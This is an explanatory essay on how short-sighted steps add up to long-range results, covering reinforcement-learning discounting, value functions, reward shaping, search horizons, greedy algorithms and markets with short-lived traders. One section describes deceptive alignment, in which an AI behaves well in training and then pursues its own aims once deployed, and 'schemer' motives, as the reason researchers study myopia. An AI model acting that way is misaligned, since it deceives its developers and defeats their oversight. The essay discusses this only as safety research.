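# Long-range outcomes from chains of short-sighted steps

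## What a horizon is and what could have one

Public lawns often have a worn footpath that no gardener laid. Each walker takes the way that is easiest underfoot at that moment and flattens the grass a little, which makes the same way easier for the next person. After a few months the lawn has a path, although nobody who crossed it was trying to make one.

In many processes, a chain of steps reaches a distant result while each step responds only to what comes next. Economists study this pattern in markets, biologists in natural selection, and computer scientists in algorithms that search and learn. It also matters in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, because some researchers have proposed that short-sightedness, or myopia, could make a capable system safe. How much protection myopia offers depends on whether the time horizon belongs to the agent that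 takes a step or to the process that the step is part of.

### Horizon, discounting and greedy choice

A horizon is how far ahead consequences can lie and still affect a choice. Current research on AI agents also uses the word for the length of a task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of "long-horizon" agents, describes how small error rates per step compound as the horizon grows. A long run does not imply foresight, because an agent can work through a thousand steps and consider only the next one each time.

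The usual mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each time step t the agent takes an action and then receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, define what the agent tries to maximize as a discounted sum of all the rewards that follow:

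Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ again. (Sutton and Barto call γ the discount rate, but economists use that phrase for a different number, which is zero when there is no discounting.) With γ = 0.9, the twentieth reward in the sum counts for about 14% of its undiscounted value, and an endless stream of rewards of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. With γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so the sum is just the current reward, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁. An agent with this objective is myopic, meaning that it chooses based only on the consequences of the current step.

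In one of the textbook's exercises, an agent repeatedly chooses between two round trips, forever. Each trip takes two steps. Going left gives a reward of 1 on the first step and nothing on the second, while going right gives nothing on the first and 2 on the second. The left trip is therefore worth 1 and the right trip 2γ, so the agent does better going left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above. The myopic agent goes left however large the delayed reward is, because its objective multiplies that reward by zero.

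Discounting is one way to describe a horizon. Another is a table of the weight each decision gives to each reward, which Abram Demski (2019) uses in the *IID vs Myopia* part of *Defining Myopia*. Under his "absolute myopia", a decision gives weight 1 to its own reward and 0 to all others. Under episodic myopia, it gives weight to every reward in the same episode, a bounded run of steps such as one game of chess, and none to rewards beyond it. A chess player of this type can plan thirty moves ahead and still be indifferent to the next game. The size of a step is also a choice. Sutton and Barto's examples of a single action range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding to go to graduate school, so calling an agent myopic conveys very little unless one specifies what counts as a step.

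A greedy choice takes the option that scores best now. When the score is the immediate reward, greedy and myopic choices are the same, and an agent can fall into what *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of language-model agents, calls a myopic trap. The study lists every action available at the first step of a task and labels an action a trap if it ranks among the best by the local score but leads somewhere much worse than at least one alternative, such as a point from which the agent can no longer reach the correct answer. The label depends on the environment and the score, not on which agent is choosing. The same greedy rule can serve long-term goals when the score is a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from each situation.

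### Why safety researchers wanted myopic agents

The worry behind the proposal is deceptive alignment. An AI system with aims of its own might behave well throughout training so that its developers do not change it, and then pursue those aims once it is in use. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the proposal, illustrates the trade-off with a button that gives an agent +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that adds up both episodes does not press the button, since pressing gives a total of −9, while an agent that counts only the present episode does. Like deception, not pressing gives up reward now for more reward later, so the essay's aim is to find agents that reliably press the button. An agent that never makes this trade has no reason to behave well in training in order to misbehave afterwards, at least if it does not reason about what copies of itself will do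 in other episodes.

This argument concerns how an agent reasons, which developers control only indirectly, through training. In myopic training, they score each action without counting the rewards of later actions, which anyone can confirm by reading the code. Myopic cognition is reasoning that aims only at the current step, however the system came to reason that way. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and acknowledges that nobody has yet characterized myopic cognition precisely.

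The game of chicken, an example in Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), shows what myopic training leaves out. Two drivers head for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a reputation for going straight wins more often, because opponents who know the reputation swerve. Training that scores only the current round does not reward building that reputation, even if opponents do remember. So the training favours moves that do well within the round, and to that extent it encourages the short-sightedness that the safety argument needs.

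Good behaviour in training is weak evidence about which kind of reasoning produced it. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several motives that could all earn high scores. An AI might want the highest return for its current action, or the highest reward for the whole episode. It might also be a schemer, which behaves well in training to serve goals that can lie decades ahead. Developers commonly train language models with one reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode earns the same return. An AI that cares only about the return for its current action then behaves exactly like one that cares about the reward for the whole episode. The difference could still matter later, because seizing control with a single action would be nearly impossible.

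### The step, the agent and the process

A horizon could belong to a single step, to an agent that persists across steps, or to the whole process. A step might be one crossing of the lawn, one trade, one vote or one call to a language model. A persisting agent might be a person who crosses the lawn every morning, or a trained model that acts many times with the same parameters. The whole process includes the chain of steps, whatever passes between them and whatever selects or orders them. For the footpath, that means all the walkers together with the grass.

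Whoever builds the model partly decides where the agent ends and its environment begins. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors, and they allow the boundary to fall in different places for different purposes.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on whether the process that created it is included. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If someone rebuilds a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat on the wall goes on switching as before, so it is not an agent on this definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also excludes thermostats because they cannot adapt to such a change. But Kenton and colleagues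 add that the thermostat's designers would probably have built a different thermostat had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt and counts as an agent. They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, where a policy frozen after training generally does not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

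The same split applies to horizons. A frozen policy can take actions that pay off much later, without weighing the future, because training favoured such actions. One part of a system can also have a short horizon when the whole does not. Demski warns that indifference in a selection process does not guarantee indifference in the agents it produces. *Non-myopia stories* describes a learner whose ordinary training favours myopia while an outer loop, a slower process that copies the best performers, favours non-myopia.

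### Effects and steering

A long-range effect is any distant result of a process, whether or not anything aimed at it. It counts as long-range steering only if the process would still reach the result after being disturbed on the way, or if the result would change when the distant payoffs changed.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and so stops the water. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so the blockage is only an effect. Long-range effects can also occur without anything steering towards them. If someone moves one ball on a billiard table a few inches while the others are in motion, the balls will probably come to rest in quite different places, and nothing in the system pulls them back towards the arrangement they would otherwise have reached. The difference between causing an outcome and steering towards it matters to anyone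 who wants to prevent a bad one. Removing one cause may be enough to stop an accident, but a process that steers can reach the same outcome another way.

### Three tests

Three questions help to find the horizon in a given process. They can have different answers for the same process.

The payoff test changes a distant payoff and checks whether the present step changes too. The idea comes from Kenton and colleagues, who test for goal-directed influence by checking whether behavior adapts when its consequences change. Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so going right finds it 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the odds reverse, and a mouse that knows about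 the change goes left.

A fair payoff test gives the agent a chance to learn that the payoff has changed. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that holds across many repetitions, which the mouse can learn about, from a change made in one run after learning has finished, which the mouse cannot respond to. Testing a frozen policy fairly therefore means retraining it with the changed payoff.

One can test for a horizon by changing only a delayed reward and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. In the left-or-right exercise, cutting the delayed reward from 2 to 1 makes an agent with γ = 0.9 switch sides, because the discounted value of that reward is now 0.9, less than the immediate reward of 1. The myopic agent's choice stays the same. A walker who cares only about the ease of today's crossing also acts the same whether a path next year would be welcome or a nuisance.

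The disturbance test is whether a process returns to its course after a disturbance. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. His example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess x = 1 and repeatedly moves x a small distance down the slope of (x² − 2)². Each step uses only the slope at the current guess. If someone overwrites the guess with another value while the program runs, later steps correct it, and given enough time the program prints the same answer.

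We need to state the range of disturbances because every basin has a boundary. Flint's function has a second minimum at minus the square root of two, so if someone changes the program's guess to −1, it settles there. A building crew replaces a wall that goes missing overnight, but it does not recover from losing all its materials and members.

A process can pass the disturbance test and fail the payoff test. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, but raising the ground at the far end does not change how it rolls now. Flint compares this with a valley that also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, a capable robot lifts the ball over it. A small change to the robot's memory can also give the system a new target, and no comparably small change does that for the ball alone. The lawn resembles the valley without the robot.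 If a gardener reseeds the path, walkers will probably wear it down again along much the same line, even if none of them wants a path. Recovery from a disturbance shows that a process steers in the broad sense, but is poor evidence that anything in the process looks ahead.

The removal test checks whether the distant result vanishes when one removes whatever passes between steps. On the lawn, worn grass carries the effect of one crossing to the next. If the grass sprang back after every crossing, people would go on crossing but no path would form. The path therefore depends on the chain and what it carries, and no single crossing could account for it. Elsewhere the carrier might be a price, a written note or a stored estimate of the future. The test can mislead if the removal also takes away something that each step needs in order to work at all. For example, builders who lose their blueprint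 every night may fail to finish the house, but this is little evidence of how far ahead they were thinking.

Removing memory is also different from removing foresight, as Demski points out. A system that predicts the next item in a sequence can use everything that came before and still be myopic, because it aims only to get the next item right. Conversely, a chess program that keeps no record of its earlier moves can still play for a checkmate many moves away, because the board preserves the results of those moves. The removal test therefore has to cover the agent's surroundings as well as its memory.

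## Greedy choices guided by an estimate of the future

Greedy choices based on an accurate value function produce the best long-term plan, although each one compares only the options available now.

### Why a greedy choice can be the best one

For example, suppose an agent faces a task with two situations, A and B. In A, it can go left, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or right, which gives no reward and leads to B. In B, the only action gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

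An agent that is greedy on reward compares 1 with 0 and goes left. If the agent also has the value function for the best course of action, it adds the discounted value of the next situation to each immediate reward. B has a value of 10 and the end of the task has a value of 0, so left gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and right gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent therefore goes right, and A has a value of 9.

The calculation is an instance of the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman popularized in the 1950s:

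V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, or state, a is an action, R is the reward, and s′ is the next state. If chance affects the result of an action, one averages over the possible results. Each line of the equation covers a single step, but V(s′) depends on the values of the states after it, and so on to the end of the task.

Acting greedily on V is optimal. If an agent always takes the maximizing action, the value of its starting state, V(s₀), equals R₁ + γV(s₁). The same equation holds at s₁, so substituting for V(s₁) gives R₁ + γR₂ + γ²V(s₂). After n substitutions, the only remaining estimate is γⁿV(sₙ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The agent therefore collects V(s₀), which by definition is the most any policy can collect.

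An agent can also store a value for each action in each state, which researchers write as Q(s, a). In the example, Q(A, left) is 1 and Q(A, right) is 9. The agent picks the action with the largest value in its current state and needs no information about where any action leads.

For most interesting tasks, such as backgammon with its roughly 10²⁰ positions, nobody can compute the exact values, so programs have to approximate them. A rough estimate is often good enough, because the choice depends only on which option ranks highest. In the example, the agent goes right for any estimate of B above about 1.11. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon played with exceptional skill, even though it may have misjudged many positions that never come up against strong opponents.

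A value function is one kind of stored estimate of the future. An overseer's approval can serve the same purpose in training, and so can a price in a market.

### Putting the future into the reward

A designer can leave the agent short-sighted and change its rewards instead. Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards during training to guide a learner towards a distant goal, is easy to do badly. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes two researchers who rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for heading towards a goal but did not penalize it for heading away. The rider learned to circle the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100 and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so without discounting an agent earns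 more by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a sequence of moves, the discounted bonuses cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and the same happens at every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every plan that begins at s₀. The bonuses therefore cannot change which plan is best, and riding in circles earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

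The choice of potential decides how much the bonus helps. Suppose the designer uses the value function itself, so that Φ(A) = 9, Φ(B) = 10 and the end of the task has potential 0. The shaped rewards are then:

- left from A: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −8
- right from A: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- the action in B: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0

An agent with a discount factor of 0 now goes right, because 0 is more than −8. With this potential, the best action in any state has a shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative shaped reward equal in size to the long-run reward the agent gives up by taking it. Going left gives up 8 because the agent collects 1 when it could have collected 9.

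Designers rarely have the true values, since finding them would amount to solving the task. For a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as a rough potential. With a rough potential, the guarantee still covers agents that count all later rewards, but a fully myopic agent can choose badly wherever the estimate ranks the actions incorrectly. The guarantee does not cover the speed of learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial Q-values and on the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can improve the result.

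An estimate of the future can have the same practical effect whether it is added to the reward or built into the agent's initial Q-values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials in its Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training safer agents, describes an overseer's forward-looking approval as a kind of reward shaping.

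### Why behaviour does not reveal a horizon

One can also turn a myopic score into a far-sighted objective. Suppose an overseer gives each action an approval score M(s, a) and a myopic agent always takes the action with the highest score. Define an ordinary reward as the score minus the discounted best score in the next state:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation with M in place of Q. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards therefore ranks actions exactly as M does, and it makes the same choices as the myopic agent. In the example, an overseer who looks ahead might score left at 1, right at 9 and the action in B at 10. The formula turns these scores into rewards of 1, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and 10, which are the rewards of the original task. (Safety researchers disagree about how much this equivalence matters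 in practice, partly because errors in approval and errors in reward may do different kinds of damage.)

Someone who watches an agent pass up the 1 at A therefore cannot tell whether it is aiming for the 10 at B or just scores "right" higher than "left". *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that every sequence of actions fits some myopic objective. One such objective gives 1 to whatever the agent did at each step and 0 to everything else. It is useless for prediction, but it shows that a record of behaviour alone can never rule out myopia.

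The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's rewards from its actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes separating immediate from future rewards as the field's fundamental challenge. People may be a particularly hard case, because behavioural research suggests that they do not discount future rewards by a constant factor per step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, showed that such agents' behaviour generally contains too little information to identify even the policy that would best serve their preferences.

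More varied observations can help identify an agent's rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that one can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from the agent's best policies under two different discount factors, or in two environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward function but look different distances ahead. Simple extensions of an existing method can wrongly give all the experts the same discount factor, but in many applications the data are enough to identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

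These results and the payoff test all rest on assumptions about what stays fixed. If an experimenter lowers the payoff at B and the agent switches to going left, the switch is evidence of foresight only if lowering the payoff left the immediate score for going right unchanged.

### How greedy improvements build foresight

The example took the value function as given, but a chain of short-sighted steps can also produce it. Policy iteration, a standard method for solving such tasks, starts with any policy and alternates between two operations. It first calculates how much reward the policy collects from each state. It then improves the policy by switching, in every state, to the action that looks best one step ahead according to those values.

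Suppose three rooms come before A. In each room the agent can stop and take a reward of 1, or walk on for no reward. The starting policy takes the 1 everywhere, including at A. The table shows the value of each state under the policy after each round of improvement.

| Round | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
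| 3 | 1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first round, the policy changes only at A, because only A is next to the 10. From room 3, walking on looks worse than stopping, since the starting policy would take the 1 at A and a delayed 1 has a value of 0.9. Once A has a value of 9, walking on from room 3 is better, and the change spreads back by one room per round. After four rounds, an agent in room 1 walks past four chances to take 1, although each round of improvement used only a one-step lookahead.

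In a finite task, policy iteration always ends at an optimal policy. If switching the action in some states looks at least as good one step ahead, then making all those switches gives a policy that is at least as good over the whole future. Each round therefore improves the policy or leaves its values unchanged. If the values do not change, they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is already optimal. Because a finite task has a finite number of policies, the improvements must eventually stop.

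Even a bad starting policy can supply useful values. In a textbook example, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid and receives a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches either of two opposite corners. An agent that moves at random needs between 14 and 22 moves on average, depending on where it starts. But squares nearer a goal corner tend to have better values, so an agent that always moves to the neighboring square with the best value takes a shortest route from any starting square and needs at most three moves.

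Modern systems use neural networks and usually improve them by gradient descent, which changes their parameters slightly in the direction that most improves the current score. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) describes the updates in a common family of reinforcement-learning methods as partial greedy improvements. Each update shifts the policy towards actions that score higher under the current evaluation, and the learning rate limits the size of the shift.

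No training update takes later updates into account. However, if the score counts reward over a whole episode, a long chain of updates can produce a network that gives up immediate reward to get more later in the episode. It could even produce a planner, which predicts the results of its possible actions and compares them.

Gradient descent lacks policy iteration's guarantee. Suppose an agent always starts in room 1, learns only from its own experience, and almost always stops. On the rare occasions when it walks on, it nearly always stops in room 2 and gets a discounted 0.9 instead of 1. Training therefore pushes it back towards stopping, and it almost never reaches A. Always stopping is a local optimum, meaning no small change improves it, although a large change would raise the return from 1 to 6.56. Policy iteration escapes this local optimum because it improves the choice at A even when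 the agent never goes there.

### How far ahead game-playing agents needed to search

Learning by random exploration should fail badly in the worst case. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, a learner may have to try nearly all possible sequences, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the task. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked why the reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time often succeeded anyway.

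The researchers built a collection of 155 environments without randomness: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of procedurally generated games and 33 small gridworlds. The tasks lasted between 10 and 200 steps. For each one, a program listed every state an agent could reach, sometimes tens of millions, so that the researchers could calculate exact values. They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps per environment.

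In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could play optimally by acting greedily on the Q-values of a policy that picks actions at random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). When the random policy's Q-values were not enough on their own, adding a few steps of lookahead usually made optimal play possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a measure of difficulty. Their simple algorithm tries every sequence of k actions from the current state, finishes each attempt with m random playthroughs, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. With A actions and a task of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps in total, or T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that lets the algorithm find an optimal policy at least half the time.

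For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵. Across the collection, predictions from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. The best earlier measure had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58.

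Despite its name, the effective horizon measures how much search a task needs, not how far ahead the important rewards are. If every correct action earns a point but all the points arrive at the end, the effective horizon stays short because random playthroughs also reach the end and provide information about it. Farquhar and colleagues use the phrase in another sense, in which a myopic agent has an effective horizon of one step.

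The 2023 study covered only environments without randomness, and its measure does not account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues addressed part of this in a follow-up later that year, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023). They added a 25% chance at each step that the environment would repeat the agent's previous action. In more than half of the environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. They also tested an algorithm that explores at random, fits a neural network to the results and then looks only a few steps ahead. It did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the environments that both of them solved, and it never succeeded where both failed. PPO or DQN solved some environments that it did not, so shallow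 lookahead explains much but not all of their success.

### When greedy steps need no estimate

In some problems, greedy choices lead to the best outcome without any estimate of the future. For example, a company connecting several towns by cable will always get the cheapest network if it lays the cheapest link first, then the next cheapest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop.

The method works because the sets of links without loops form a matroid. In a matroid, every subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and whenever one allowed set is larger than another, some member of the larger set can be added to the smaller one to make another allowed set. An early greedy choice therefore never prevents a better total later, and the greedy method finds the best set in any matroid, whatever the weights of the items. If the second condition fails, the greedy method gives a wrong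 answer for some weights.

For other problems, the greedy method has a weaker guarantee. A scoring function is submodular if each item adds less as the collection grows, as when a new sensor covers ground that other sensors already cover. Suppose also that adding an item never lowers the score and that the task is to choose k items. At any step, adding all k items of the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best score. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those items would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy method therefore reaches at least 63% of the best score, and no method that checks a reasonable number of sets can guarantee more in general.

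Without such structure, a greedy method can fail on very small problems. Suppose a cashier has to pay 6 with as few coins as possible from coins of 1, 3 and 4. Always taking the largest coin that fits uses three coins (4, 1 and 1), while two 3s would do. A value function, here a table of how many coins each remaining amount needs, fixes this. Taking a 4 leaves 2, which needs two more coins, while taking a 3 leaves 3, which needs only one, so the greedy choice is now a 3.

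### Applying the three tests

The payoff test cuts the payoff at B from 10 to 1. Going right then has a discounted value of only 0.9, so the agent should go left. An agent with the old value function still goes right, because its choice depends on the stored 10 rather than the current payoff. It switches only after something updates the estimate. The greedy rule therefore fails the test on its own but passes when combined with the procedure that maintains its values.

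An agent with a complete value function does well on the disturbance test. If someone moves the agent to another square in the grid, it takes a shortest route from there, whereas an agent that follows a fixed list of moves would probably end up in the wrong place. Damage to the values is more serious. If someone overwrites the value of B with 0, the agent goes left, and it keeps doing so unless policy iteration or some other learning process is still running to correct the number.

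The removal test gives an unusually clear result. Without the value function, the agent can still compare the rewards of 1 and 0, and it goes left. The greedy rule still works but the foresight is gone, so the foresight must have come from the estimate. Wiping the memory of an agent with shaped rewards would show nothing, because its estimate is in the reward. The experimenter would have to remove the bonus instead.

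The cable company has no estimate of the future to remove. If the price of an expensive link falls a little, the company still lays the same cheap link first, so its present step fails the payoff test. But a later step compares the new prices, so the finished network may include the expensive link instead of another. The whole process therefore responds to a distant payoff that has no effect on the current step.

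## Markets with short-lived traders

In a market, the price stores an estimate of the future. Nobody has to compute it centrally, and traders may care only about their next sale.

### From next year's price to a distant harvest

Suppose a young forest will yield timber worth 1,000 in 30 years and nothing before then. Each owner plans to keep it for one year. Money in the bank earns 5% interest, and the first owner could fell the trees now and sell the wood for 100.

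Someone who buys the forest one year before the harvest will pay up to 1,000/1.05 = 952, because 952 in the bank would also grow to 1,000. The previous owner expects to sell for 952, so will pay up to 907. Thirty years before the harvest, the price is 1,000/1.05³⁰, or about 231. The first owner can fell the trees for 100 or sell the forest next year for about 243, so does better by leaving them standing. Later owners do too, as long as the standing forest is worth more than its wood, even if they don't care about the harvest or won't live to see it.

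The same reasoning applies to any asset. If traders do not demand extra pay for taking risks, today's price is next year's expected income and price, discounted by one year:

pₜ = E[dₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₁] / (1 + r)

Here d is the income from the asset, r is the interest rate and E is the average over possible outcomes. At a lower price, buyers would earn more than the bank pays and would bid the price up. At a higher price, owners would rather sell and put the money in the bank. The formula is the Bellman equation without a choice of action, and its discount factor is 1/(1 + r), or about 0.95 for the forest.

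Next year's price follows the same rule, so one can substitute for it, then for the price after that, and so on. After n substitutions:

pₜ = E[dₜ₊₁/(1 + r) + dₜ₊₂/(1 + r)² + … + dₜ₊ₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + pₜ₊ₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ]

If the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, the price equals the discounted value of everything the asset will ever pay, which economists call its fundamental value. This condition rules out bubbles, in which buyers pay more than the fundamental value because they expect to resell at an even higher price. The forest meets the condition because nothing is left to resell after the harvest.

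### Insecure ownership and costs that buyers ignore

The forest's price depends on each owner's confidence that they will still have it to sell. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone seizes the forest without compensation, each year of waiting multiplies the price by 0.95/1.05 instead of 1/1.05.

| Years to harvest | Price with secure ownership | Price with a 5% yearly risk of seizure |
|---|---|---|
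| 30 | 231 | 50 |
| 20 | 377 | 135 |
| 10 | 614 | 368 |
| 1 | 952 | 905 |

With 30 years to go, the forest is worth 50 standing and 100 felled, so the owner fells it, despite being no more short-sighted than before. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay on how economists model advanced AI, points out that most economic models assume secure property rights, although these rights depend on a state that is able and willing to enforce them.

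Prices also leave out harm that no later buyer will bear. If an owner damages a forest's soil, the next buyer offers less, so the owner loses money right away even though the harvest is decades off. But if the owner uses a pesticide that will poison a village's wells in 30 years, buyers offer as much as before, because the harm will fall on the villagers. If a law made whoever owns the forest liable for the wells, buyers would offer less today.

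### Bubbles

The price rule alone does not tie a price to any payoff. An asset that never pays anything has a fundamental value of zero, but a price of 100 this year, 105 next year and 110.25 the year after also satisfies the rule. Each owner earns 5%, just as the forest's owners do.

Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, argued that bubbles rely on short-sighted traders and disappear if traders plan over the whole future. In a fixed group of traders, anyone who overpays must plan to sell to someone else in the group, and these plans cannot all succeed.

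*Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* (Tirole, 1985) then studied an economy in which each person lives for two periods and new buyers keep arriving. A bubble can last in this economy only if the interest rate without it would be lower than the growth rate. With 5% interest and 2% growth, a bubble that started at 1% of national income would exceed national income after about 160 years. At some point young buyers could not afford it, and traders who foresee this will not start the chain. With 1% interest and 2% growth, the bubble shrinks relative to the economy and can continue indefinitely.

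Markets with short-lived traders are more open to bubbles than markets with a fixed group of far-sighted ones, but what later buyers can afford still limits bubbles. *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* (1997) found that the conditions allowing bubbles among rational traders are relatively fragile. In *Comment on ‘Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations’*, Pham and Toda (2025) gave a counterexample to one of Tirole's 1985 results, that bubbles are sometimes necessary when an asset pays dividends. Tirole's main insight still holds for assets that pay no dividends.

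Economists also disagree about how much harm bubbles do. In Tirole's 1985 model, a low interest rate is a sign that people have invested too much in capital, and a bubble helps by absorbing some of their savings. In Grossman and Yanagawa's model, from *Asset Bubbles and Endogenous Growth* (1993), investment also drives long-run growth, so a bubble slows growth and leaves every generation born after it appears worse off.

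### Guesses about other traders' guesses

Even without a lasting bubble, a price can differ from what traders believe the asset is worth. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) turned this comparison into a model in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*.

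In the model, an asset pays an unknown amount on a final date, and each trader holds it for only one period. All traders see the same public forecast, and each also has a private estimate. Someone who will sell tomorrow needs to predict what tomorrow's buyers will believe. The public forecast is especially useful for this because the buyers will have seen it too.

Suppose the public forecast for the forest's harvest is 1,000 but the true value will be 1,200. Traders' private estimates are as reliable as the forecast and correct on average. Ignoring interest, traders who weight the two equally will value the harvest at 1,100 on average. Traders one sale earlier have to guess that average. They know that half of it comes from the forecast of 1,000, and their own beliefs about the true value average 1,100, so their guesses average 1,050. One sale earlier still, the average guess is 1,025. Each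 additional round of guessing halves the weight on the true value.

A single rational person would not have this problem, because their best guess today of what they will believe tomorrow is what they believe today. This rule fails for the average belief of people who have different information.

In the full model, traders also learn from past prices, although random changes in supply make those prices hard to interpret. The price still begins too close to the public forecast. It moves towards the true value more slowly than the average belief and matches that belief only on the last trading date. The gap is smaller when traders are more willing to take risks or have more precise private information.

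Short horizons contribute to the problem. Allen and colleagues solved a two-period version with very noisy supply, in which traders who stay until the end rely less on the public forecast in the first period than short-lived traders do. But they cite other economists' simulations, which suggest the difference may not be very large.

### Why patient traders end up with the wealth

Trading also changes who holds the wealth, which can lengthen a market's horizon even if nobody becomes more patient. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient households would eventually own all of a society's capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that cannot borrow against future wages. In the steady state of his model, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

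Two traders are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose they have discount factors of 0.97 and 0.95, agree on the probability of every event, and get satisfaction equal to the logarithm of what they consume. An extra unit of consumption then adds 1/c to satisfaction, where c is current consumption. Each trader plans so that the discounted benefit of an extra unit, βᵗ/cₜ, is proportional to the price of consumption in period t (β is the trader's discount factor). Since both face the same prices, the patient trader's consumption divided by the impatient trader's is:

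constant × (0.97/0.95)ᵗ

The ratio grows by about 2% per period and about eightfold in 100 periods. If the two traders start with equal consumption, the patient one accounts for 89% of their combined consumption after 100 periods and more than 98% after 200.

This shift in wealth changes prices. In an economy of constant size, a market would price the forest at about 215 if it had only the impatient traders and about 401 if it had only the patient ones. As the patient traders come to dominate, leaving more forests standing becomes worthwhile.

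Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 2006 that accurate beliefs matter as well as patience. Suppose the traders can bet on the toss of a fair coin each period. The impatient trader knows the coin is fair, while the patient one thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. The losses from this mistake almost exactly cancel the gains from patience. If the patient trader instead thinks the chance of heads is 65%, the impatient trader ends up with nearly everything.

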